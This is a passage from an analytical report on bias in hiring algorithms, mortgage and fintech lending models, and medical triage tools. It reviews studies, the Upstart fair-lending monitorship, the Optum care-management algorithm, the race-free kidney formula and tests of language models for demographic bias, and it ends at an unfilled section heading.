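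| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched | 0.85 |

The gap was largest when the algorithm was used alone and smallest when recruiters combined it with their own search. The improvement came mainly from their search. The ratio was 0.79 among candidates recruiters picked from the recommended list and 0.88 among those they found afterwards. Kaya and Bogers conclude that looking at the recommendations first benefits the later search.

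That conclusion is stronger than the design allows. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the list, based partly on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so they may have used it for vacancies that had more suitable women available. The ratio also compares all the women and men in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the job, so some of the gap may reflect differences in occupation. The ratio measures unequal outcomes, only part of which may be bias as this report defines it.

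The recruiters' behaviour is also hard to explain. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have been aiming, consciously or not, for a more diverse list. But Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, so they would have had to guess gender from the rest of the CV.

Other research that Kaya and Bogers cite is less encouraging about human oversight. In one study, experienced recruiters became less careful when the algorithm was good and did better with a worse one. In another, researchers gave people lists of candidates that an algorithm had balanced by gender. The balancing reduced bias in some professions, but in others people's preferences were strong enough to bring it back.

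Software can still help expose human bias by keeping records of what recruiters do. On one recruitment platform, researchers found that people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4–19% fewer contact messages than other citizens. The researchers did not need to invent applicants, because the platform had logged the recruiters' behaviour.

Those records are useful only if they include group membership. In September 2021 Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender, to keep recruiters from taking it into account. Kaya and Bogers so had to infer gender from first names, which works well in Denmark, but inferring race or disability this way would be much less reliable. They found a gender gap in the algorithm's recommendations, and think the algorithm may have learned it from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs. Jobindex did not retrain the model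 during the 27 months they studied.

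## Lending: loan officers, automated underwriting and fairer models

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most US mortgage lenders to report the applications they receive, including the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. The government publishes much of this information. The requirement applies whether a loan officer or a program makes the decision, so mortgage lending shows how much good records help in either case.

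### What the mortgage records contain

Each public record lists the lender, the applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio, the size and purpose of the loan, the neighbourhood, the outcome and any automated underwriting system the lender used. A lender that denies a loan reports its reasons from a standard list. According to *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), lenders reported about 10 million home loan applications for 2023. For conventional home purchase loans, lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants, 12.0% of Hispanic white applicants, 9.0% of Asian applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants.

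Anyone can find these gaps, and break them down by lender, without sending fictitious applications. But the public records omit credit scores, savings and employment history, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a gap reflects differences in applicants' finances. They also omit whether borrowers repaid, so outsiders cannot run an outcome test. Regulators hold a fuller, confidential version of the records. Agarwal and colleagues cite research finding that racial gaps remain after adjusting for credit score, income, debt, loan size and the loan's share of the property's value. In the confidential data, lenders were also more likely to give "Other" as the reason for denying applicants of colour than for denying comparable white applicants.

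### Loan officers and online lenders

Interest rates allow a cleaner test of discrimination than denials, because the lender often carries little of the default risk. Two government-sponsored companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, guarantee many US mortgages and set their fees mainly by credit score and loan-to-value ratio. If two borrowers match on both, a difference in their rates is hard to justify by risk. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) used this reasoning and found that Latino and Black borrowers paid significantly higher rates than white borrowers of equivalent risk, costing them over $450 million a year in total.

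Online lenders (fintechs) had racial gaps similar to those of traditional lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their gaps were smaller on loans made in 2009–2015 and insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency, and on FHA refinancing loans from 2018–2019. A widely quoted 2019 working paper by the same team was more favourable to software. It put the annual cost at $765 million and reported that fintechs discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders. The published version supports the narrower claim that automation reduced the gap in some parts of the market.

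Borrowers can also pay an upfront fee, called points, in exchange for a lower rate. Hollier (2020), in *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown*, reports that Federal Reserve economists found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid rates 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points higher than white borrowers, but paid fewer points, which offset the difference. This is a serious objection to treating a gap in rates as a gap in cost, but it does not settle whether lenders offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points.

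Loans made during the COVID-19 pandemic give stronger evidence that automation can help. The US Paycheck Protection Program paid private lenders to distribute more than $800 billion to small businesses. The government guaranteed every loan in full and fixed its size as a share of payroll, so lenders had no financial reason to worry about default. But they could not process all the applications at once and had to choose whom to serve first. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) inferred business owners' race from their names and locations, and found that Black-owned firms received 26.5% of fintechs' loans but only 3.3% of small banks' loans.

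Much of that difference arose because the lenders could profitably serve different kinds of firms. Automated lenders could afford to make smaller loans and did not need a nearby branch. To isolate the effect of automation, Howell and colleagues studied small banks that outsourced their loan processing to a software company partway through the program. The share of these banks' loans going to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks, from a baseline of 4.4%. After adjusting for loan size, location and other characteristics of the firms, the increase was 4.3 points.

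They also had data on about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace, Lendio, had routed almost at random, so applicants did not choose their lender. Fintechs approved Black-owned firms as often as others. Conventional lenders were 3.9 points less likely to fund a Black-owned firm. The effect of automation was larger in areas with more measured hostility towards Black people, which suggests that it removed some discrimination by staff. (One of the economists works for Ocrolus, a company that processes financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data.)

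This corrected an institution without anyone having to change a loan officer's mind. But the software mostly did clerical work such as checking payrolls. It did not have to predict who would repay, and an underwriting model could introduce its own bias when making that prediction.

### Who gains when predictions improve

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) uses US mortgage data to compare a traditional statistical model of default with machine-learning models, which can find more complicated patterns. A more flexible model may capture real relationships that the old one missed, and it may also use a borrower's race indirectly by inferring it from other details. In a VoxEU summary, the economists report that the machine-learning model rated about 65% of white and Asian borrowers as less risky than the traditional model did, compared with about 50% of Black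 and Hispanic borrowers. Approvals would probably rise in every group, but Fuster and colleagues found that average loan prices could increase for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

A better model can therefore widen a gap between groups even if it treats people of equal risk more alike. To check whether it treats them alike, an auditor needs to know how the loans turned out. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, had that information for 79,251 personal loans from a large US fintech, along with every variable in its risk model. The company estimated borrowers' race from names and addresses, because the law generally bars lenders from collecting it for personal loans.

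Coots and colleagues used Becker's profit-based form of the outcome test, which compares the lender's returns instead of repayment rates. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to each group should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1%, against 8.3% for men. The lender had therefore charged women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little. The researchers rebuilt the risk model and traced the gaps at least partly to its predictions, which overestimated women's risk and underestimated that of Black borrowers.

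Adding race and gender to the model corrected both errors. It would also have lowered approvals for Black applicants by 3 points and raised them for women by 1.5. But fair lending law forbids lenders from using such a model, so the company could not legally make this simple correction even though the bias was measurable. The test covered only the pricing of loans the company made, so it could not show whether the company had wrongly rejected people.

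### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Agarwal and colleagues tested four small open language models on 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They matched each neighbourhood to a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area with similar relative income. Each model assessed every application twice. The applicant's finances stayed the same, and only the neighbourhood's relative income and percentage of minority residents changed.

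Three models denied the minority-neighbourhood version clearly more often. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 for a version of Llama adapted for finance and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 34.0% when the same applicants appeared to be in white neighbourhoods.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had an average gap of only 0.6 points, but its reasons for denial differed between the minority and white versions. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it cited "Other" in 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the white ones. An applicant cannot fix or dispute that reason. In some cases, the finance model cited applicants' credit history more often in minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained none. An audit that counted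 only approvals would have missed both problems.

Instructions to be fair did not reliably narrow the gap. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood's make-up cut its gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but the same instruction raised Qwen's from 4.1 to 4.6. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to act as a fair lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1. The researchers did not test the most direct fix, leaving the percentage of minority residents out of the prompt.

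These results are a warning about one way of using language models, but they are weak evidence about actual lending. Lenders are more likely to use larger commercial systems. The prompts also left out credit scores and savings, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood, and used a chat format that most of the models were not trained on.

### Searching for a fairer model

A lender can often reduce a racial gap in lending without using race as an input, because many models predict default about equally well. Their predictions tend to be similar for the safest and riskiest applicants but differ for people near the cutoff. Choosing a different model can therefore change who gets a loan while barely changing the lender's losses.

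Suppose a lender tests two models on 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people who borrowed in the past, so it knows who repaid. Each model would approve 1,200 of them. Both would approve the same 1,100 people, and each would approve 100 whom the other would reject.

| | Existing model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| White borrowers approved | 700 (70%) | 660 (66%) |
| Black borrowers approved | 500 (50%) | 540 (54%) |
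| Impact ratio | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Defaults among those approved | 60 (5.00%) | 61 (5.08%) |

The alternative raises the impact ratio from 0.71 to 0.82 but adds one default in 1,200 loans. It also approves 40 fewer white borrowers, because the example holds the number of loans fixed. A real test is harder because a lender has no repayment records for people it turned down, which is known as the selective labels problem.

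Two models built by Coots and colleagues were almost equally accurate, yet their approval rates for Black applicants differed by 3 percentage points. In 66.5% of comparisons, the model without race and gender gave a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who repaid. The model that included race and gender did so in 66.7%. The model with the higher Black approval rate was the one that misjudged Black borrowers' risk, so a search that looks only at approval rates could narrow the approval gap by making another kind of error worse.

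### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart is an online lending platform whose models use unusual information, including where applicants studied. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, concluded in a report that similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the report. That December the company, the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax test the model and publish its findings.

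Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) found no evidence that individual variables were acting as close stand-ins for race, sex or national origin. It did find that the model approved Black applicants less often, by a margin large enough to require a search for alternatives. The monitor recommended requiring that search when the impact ratio is below 0.90, though a ratio that low does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. Interest rates also differed between groups, but by too little to trigger a search.

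The monitor changed the model's training settings, tried different combinations of variables, and found an alternative that would have reduced the gap for Black applicants and probably still met Upstart's needs. The alternative predicted default almost exactly as well as the existing model. But Upstart also predicts whether people will repay early, which affects investors' returns, and the alternative did slightly worse on the combined measure. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended that the company use its method on future versions rather than adopt that alternative.

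The parties then disagreed about how much accuracy an alternative could lose. The monitor estimated how much the existing model's performance might vary by chance, and proposed accepting any fairer model whose performance fell within that range. Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly.

A larger version of the lending example shows why this matters. If every number in the table is multiplied by 100, each model approves 120,000 people. Chance could easily move the existing model's 5.00% default rate by about 0.12 percentage points either way, so the alternative, at 5.08%, would pass a test like the monitor's. But both models approve the same 110,000 people, so the whole difference comes from the 10,000 whom each approves alone. Of these, 1,000 default under the existing model and 1,100 under the alternative. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 85, so a direct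 comparison would show that the alternative is less accurate.

Upstart's comparison is better at showing whether a difference is real, while the one used by the monitor, Relman Colfax, is meant to show whether it is large enough to matter. Upstart argued that the company depends on lenders and investors who care a great deal about accuracy, and that the monitor's approach would compromise its models unacceptably. Relman Colfax replied that developers build a model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so a fairer alternative will usually score a little lower. A company that insists on equal accuracy would therefore rarely adopt one, and its testing could end up being only for show. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

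No court or regulator decided the question, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including testing before every update. It also developed its own way of finding fairer models, but the monitor did not validate it. The company called the approval gap for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge" in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. So a cooperative company and a capable auditor found a gap and a possible remedy, but could not agree on whether the company had to use it.

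### The law in late 2026

The Upstart dispute rested on the assumption that the law required lenders to adopt a fairer model if it served their needs about as well. Federal agencies no longer take that position. President Donald Trump justified his executive order of April 2025 by arguing that disparate-impact rules push organisations to take race into account. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, published a rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Husch Blackwell, this was the first time in almost 50 years that the regulator had said the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't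 enforce disparate impact*).

The CFPB's argument rests partly on the Act's wording, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the bureau reads this phrase as excluding the mere effects of a policy. Supporters of the change also cite lower compliance costs and less litigation. Opponents say that lenders can exclude people through neutral-looking rules, and that software may make this harder to see. In October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the rule. They are also challenging new limits on programs that extend credit to disadvantaged groups and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. This was the second lawsuit against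 the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, and courts may still reject the bureau's reading.

The change is likely to matter more for software than for loan officers. An officer who favours white applicants is committing disparate treatment, which remains illegal. A model that isn't given applicants' race can still produce a large racial gap without anyone intending it, and disparate impact was the main legal theory for challenging such gaps. The *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* from before the change describes examiners assessing whether lenders had searched for less discriminatory alternatives, which gave lenders that expected an examination a reason to search.

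Lenders still have a commercial reason to correct some errors. A lender that overestimates women's risk may lose good customers to a competitor. But it has little financial reason to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller racial gap, and even less to accept a small loss of accuracy to narrow that gap. Some lenders may now worry that choosing a model for its racial results will invite a claim of disparate treatment.

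Other laws still give lenders a reason to look for fairer models. The CFPB's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015, but personal loans like Upstart's mostly fall outside it. States can also set their own rules, and New Jersey has adopted one on disparate impact. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents lenders, asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule forces lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This argument holds for the repair that Coots and colleagues tested, which used race to score each applicant. It holds less clearly for the monitor's search at Upstart, which used race to compare models but not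 to score applicants.

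## Medical triage: whether a known bias gets removed

The health algorithm in Mullainathan's column is the best-known case of researchers tracing a bias to one design choice and showing how to reduce it. Their fix cut the bias by 84% in a test on 3.7 million patients' records. More than four years later, the study's first author told the US Senate that he did not know whether the manufacturer was selling the fixed version or the original.

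### Equally risky on paper, but sicker

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a program that US health systems use to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

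The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the program if their risk scores were in the top 3%. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them. The algorithm calculated the scores from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but did not use race.

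Obermeyer and colleagues used data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. They compared Black and white patients with the same score by counting their active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the cutoff for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

A count of diagnoses could understate illness in patients who see doctors less often, because they have fewer chances to be diagnosed. The researchers therefore also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia.

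The gap arose because the algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost in the following year, and hospitals treated that as a prediction of how much care the patient needed. Black patients in the sample cost more on average than white patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but they were much sicker. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less than white patients. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

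All these patients had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some patients had trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, and that others distrusted doctors or received worse treatment from them. They cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

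The algorithm's cost predictions were close to unbiased. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. This helps explain why earlier checks had not exposed the problem. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, but it measured how accurately they predicted cost. An algorithm that predicted cost more accurately would have scored better on that evaluation but still understated Black patients' illness.

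### Access through a customer

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the product, and this gave them the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict and the patients' later medical records. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis, and they signed no confidentiality agreement that limited what they could report.

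This shows a way around the secrecy that critics of algorithms worry about, since a vendor's customer may hold enough data for an audit. But the customer has to agree, and an outsider cannot easily repeat the work. Privacy law kept the patient records confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues published their code with an artificial dataset. The study also needed people who could link insurance claims to laboratory results and who thought to ask whether the algorithm should predict cost.

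### What a different label changed

The study's most quoted figure comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, data which no algorithm has in advance, so it measures the size of the problem but does not predict what a repaired product would do.

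In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same hospital's data. The models differed only in their label, the outcome each learned to predict, and none used race. The table describes the 3% of patients each model rated as highest risk.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
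|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the program partly to save money. Such a hospital might compromise by predicting avoidable costs, since care management is meant to prevent emergencies.

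After finishing the study, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the label with one that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, an 84% reduction.

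This is strong evidence that a biased algorithm can be easy to repair once someone has found the cause, but it comes from a calculation on stored records. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they hoped to include the improvements in "a future round of algorithm development".

### What the manufacturer and hospitals did next

The manufacturer, UnitedHealth Group's Optum, was less welcoming in public than in its technical work with the researchers. According to Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* (2019), the company thanked the researchers for confirming that the model predicted cost well, but called their conclusions misleading. It said hospitals were supposed to combine the score with other information, most importantly the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

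The study had already tested that defence at one hospital. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had ignored doctors' judgment and picked patients at random within each band of risk scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%. Doctors could have corrected much of the algorithm's bias while still using its scores, but at this hospital they corrected little or none of it.

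There were early signs that others would act. Mullainathan wrote in December 2019 that his team had offered health systems free help in building an unbiased replacement, with "many takers". The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) tested its own risk models for racial bias using the study's definition. Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay* describes an initiative, founded in November 2019, that helped health systems list the algorithms they used and check them for bias. In a free guide, the initiative also told organisations to retrain biased algorithms or stop using them. *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay* does not give the number of algorithms changed as a result.

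Obermeyer gave the fullest public account of the aftermath at a February 2024 hearing, recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026). He said he had worked unpaid with the company's technical staff to rebuild the algorithm, but that it was "not totally clear what has happened" since. No company selling cost-predicting algorithms of this kind had publicly said it had stopped using them. In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), Obermeyer went further, saying many of the biased algorithms remained in use.

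The committee's chair, Ron Wyden, suggested at the hearing that 100 million patients were still affected. He then told colleagues that this was Obermeyer's judgment, but Obermeyer had not endorsed the number. He had estimated that about 150 million people a year were affected in 2019. When asked about the present, Obermeyer said he believed the cost-predicting algorithms were still in use and had seen no evidence that they had been withdrawn.

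No public record appears to show that Optum replaced the cost label in the product it sells, or how many hospitals changed how they choose patients. Optum may have replaced the label without announcing it, but outsiders cannot confirm this, and patients could not tell whether their hospital still used the old version.

Mullainathan was therefore right that this bias was technically easy to fix, but the case does not show that anyone fixed it in practice. This may be partly because some customers wanted a cost predictor, as Rambachan and colleagues had suggested, which would leave a developer serving them with no technical error to correct.

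Obermeyer proposed that public health programs such as Medicare use their buying power to change this. They could refuse to pay for a tool labelled as predicting health needs if it really predicts costs, and could have each tool's predictions checked on independent data for every protected group. An auditor would not need white-box access, only the predictions and data on the patients' later health. Obermeyer co-founded a company that offers such checks free of charge. KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash* reports that Democrats at the hearing wanted regulation, while Republicans did not want to move quickly.

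### How nurses rate urgency

In an emergency department, a nurse has a few minutes to decide who should be seen first. Many US hospitals rate urgency with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment to 5 for those who need little more than an examination. *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* cites several studies in which nonwhite patients consistently received less urgent ratings on this scale.

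A less urgent rating shows bias only if the patients being compared were equally ill. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared nurses' ratings with the care patients went on to receive, using records of more than five million visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California. Nurses rated 3.3% of patients as less urgent than they turned out to be, and this was 18.5% more likely for Black patients than for white patients. Applied to the overall rate, that is about six extra cases per 1,000 visits. Black patients were also 4.6% more likely to be rated as too urgent, which suggests that nurses judged them less accurately in both directions.

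Like the cost algorithm, this method treats the care a patient received as a measure of the care the patient needed. If doctors wrongly withheld urgent treatment from some Black patients, the nurses' decisions to rate those patients as less urgent would look correct in the records, and the study would understate the bias.

Women face a similar problem with pain. *Gender disparity in analgesic treatment of emergency department patients with acute abdominal pain* (Chen, Shofer and colleagues, 2008) found that among 981 adults at one urban hospital, women waited a median of 65 minutes for pain relief and men 49, although both groups reported similar pain. *Sex bias in pain management decisions* (Guzikevits, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues, 2024) found that in Israeli and US hospital records, women were less likely than men with the same complaints to be prescribed pain relief. In an experiment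 from the same paper, 109 health professionals read about a patient in pain, and those told the patient was a woman rated the pain as less severe.

Researchers didn't need a vendor's permission for any of this work, and hospital records made the gaps about as easy to measure as the algorithm's. Knowing what to change is harder. The severity index was meant to make nurses' judgments more consistent, but the racial gap in California appeared in hospitals that were using it. A study like this can show that nurses underrate some patients, but not what each nurse noticed or ignored, so it doesn't identify a fix comparable to replacing the algorithm's cost label.

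Replacing human judgment with a scoring rule does not guarantee an improvement. *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* compared a machine-learning model with three established scores that hospitals use to identify patients at risk of dying. It tested whether each tool was equally likely to recognise patients who later died across racial groups. Two of the established scores were significantly biased. The third score and the machine-learning model showed no significant bias, and the model was the most accurate overall.

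### A race adjustment that anyone could read

The standard formula for estimating kidney function explicitly adjusted for race, so anyone who read it could see the adjustment. It uses creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys are failing. In 1999 a team led by the kidney specialist Andrew Levey published a version that gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. The team had found that Black participants tended to have more creatinine at the same level of measured kidney function. A widely used successor from 2009 made a smaller adjustment, multiplying Black patients' results by 1.159.

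A higher estimate makes a patient look healthier, which can delay treatment. In the United States, patients who are not on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate falls to 20. Suppose the formula gives 18 before the race adjustment. A white patient qualifies, but for a Black patient the formula multiplies 18 by 1.159 and gives 20.9, so the patient has to wait until their kidneys get worse.

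Some hospitals dropped the race adjustment well before the profession did, including Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in 2017. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020), Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones listed the kidney formula among many medical tools that adjusted for race, and argued that these adjustments could steer care away from Black patients. The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force that year. In September 2021, 22 years after the original adjustment became public, the task force recommended a new formula without race.

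The transplant system moved faster. In July 2022, the national network that sets organ allocation rules banned race-based estimates. In January 2023, it began requiring hospitals to find Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and backdate their waiting time. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,300 patients had received an average of two years' credit toward their waiting time.

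This correction is better documented than the one made to the health algorithm, and it included compensation for some of the people harmed. The network could order every transplant hospital to make the change and could check its own waiting list to see whether they had. No organisation had comparable authority over the algorithms that choose patients for care management.

Whether the new formula is less biased depends on what the comparison holds fixed. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021), Inker, Eneanya and colleagues compared the formulas with direct measurements of kidney function. The table gives the typical error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. A positive number means the formula overestimated kidney function.

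| | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2021 formula, without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

The old formula treats Black patients differently from others with the same blood test, and it overstates their kidney function. The new formula treats the same blood test the same way in both groups, but the gap between the groups' errors is larger and in the opposite direction. Black patients may now qualify for a transplant earlier than others with the same true kidney function. Doctors can reduce these errors with an additional test for cystatin C, another substance in the blood. This history shows that a profession can completely replace a written rule, but it is weaker evidence that doing so removes every difference between equally sick patients.

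### Language models and the same emergency cases

Language models can now recommend how urgently a patient needs care, and researchers can test them for bias by changing the patient's social details while keeping the medical details the same. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, using nine models and 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. They wrote 32 versions of each case. One gave no social information, and the others added labels such as the patient's race, income, housing situation, sexual orientation or gender identity. The models recommended how urgently to treat each patient, which tests to order, what treatment to give and whether to assess the patient's mental health. They produced more than 1.7 million answers.

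The labels changed the models' recommendations. Models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as in the physicians' baseline. They were more likely to recommend advanced scans such as CT and MRI for patients described as having high incomes, and often suggested basic tests or none for those with lower incomes.

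The income gap resembles the inequality in care that biased the health algorithm. The models tended to rate Black patients as more urgent, which is the reverse of the racial gap among nurses. That is not necessarily a benefit, because an unnecessary procedure carries risks and moving one patient up the queue makes somebody else wait.

In a later study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health assistant 60 cases in 16 versions each. Changing the patient's race or gender had no statistically significant effect, although the sample was too small to rule out medically important differences. The assistant still underrated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. In borderline cases, it was much more likely to change its advice when the description said a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.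 A hospital that tested the assistant only for racial gaps could have approved it even though it sends many seriously ill people home.

Neither study measured clinicians' bias by having them rate the relabelled cases, although physicians provided the medical standard for judging the models. The results therefore cannot show whether a hospital would treat patients more equally with these models or without them. Such a comparison is possible, since the pain experiment gave health professionals the same patient with only the sex changed. Testing people would take much longer than testing models, because each nurse can read only a few cases and would soon notice the same patient under another label.

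## How far biased people and institutions can be changed

Reviews of the research support Mullainathan's doubts about implicit bias training. But an institution can change the procedure its staff follow, or the pressure on them to be fair, without changing anyone's mind. The evidence on these changes is more encouraging, though patchy.

### Changing minds

Implicit bias is an automatic association, such as linking Black people with danger, that may influence even someone who sincerely rejects it. Psychologists usually measure it with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words and pictures. A person's score indicates bias if they sort more slowly when Black faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words.

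*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Most studies concerned relations between social groups, and others covered topics such as addiction. Encouraging people to aim for less biased responses lowered their scores on implicit measures by 0.29 standard deviations, and exercises meant to directly weaken the mental association being measured lowered them by 0.23. Among the procedures meant to reduce bias, only the direct exercises had a statistically significant effect on behaviour, and that effect was only 0.10 standard deviations.

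Forscher and colleagues found no sign that changes in people's scores on implicit bias tests led to changes in their behaviour. If implicit bias causes discrimination, lowering it should reduce discrimination, and poor measurement may have hidden that link. But an employer has little reason to expect fairer hiring from a course that has only been shown to improve test scores.

Hardly any evidence shows how long the effects last. About 84% of the samples came from single-session studies that tested people only afterwards, and only 6.7% came from studies that followed people over time. Forscher says in the University of Arkansas' *Research Examines the Link Between Unconscious Bias and Behavior* that popular discussion often assumes the effects of training last, though "barely any" of the studies had tried to find out.

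Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2020) reviewed 418 randomised experiments from 2007 to 2019 in *Prejudice Reduction*. Most of the experiments measured self-reported attitudes. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations, which would move someone's feelings towards Black people from 40 to about 48 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The table shows how much the effect varied with the size of the experiment, and its last column converts each effect to this 0 to 100 scale.

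| People who received the intervention | Average effect (standard deviations) | Change on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 0.61 | 13 |
| 26–34 | 0.42 | 9 |
| 35–48 | 0.37 | 8 |
| 49–77 | 0.34 | 7 |
| 78 or more | 0.19 | 4 |

Publication bias would produce this pattern. A small experiment reaches statistical significance only if its result is large, and journals prefer significant results, so small experiments with weak results tend to go unpublished. Paluck and colleagues extrapolated the trend to an experiment with almost no sampling error and predicted an effect close to zero. The largest experiments did find a small effect, but 0.36 is almost certainly too high.

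There is even less evidence on diversity training, though organisations often turn to it after a scandal. The review found six experiments. The two with large samples had an average effect of 0.07, and only one of the six tested a course as a large employer would run it.

Some field experiments in the review changed how people behaved towards another group without changing their attitudes. This suggests that an institution may be able to reduce discrimination by staff who remain prejudiced.

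### Changing procedures

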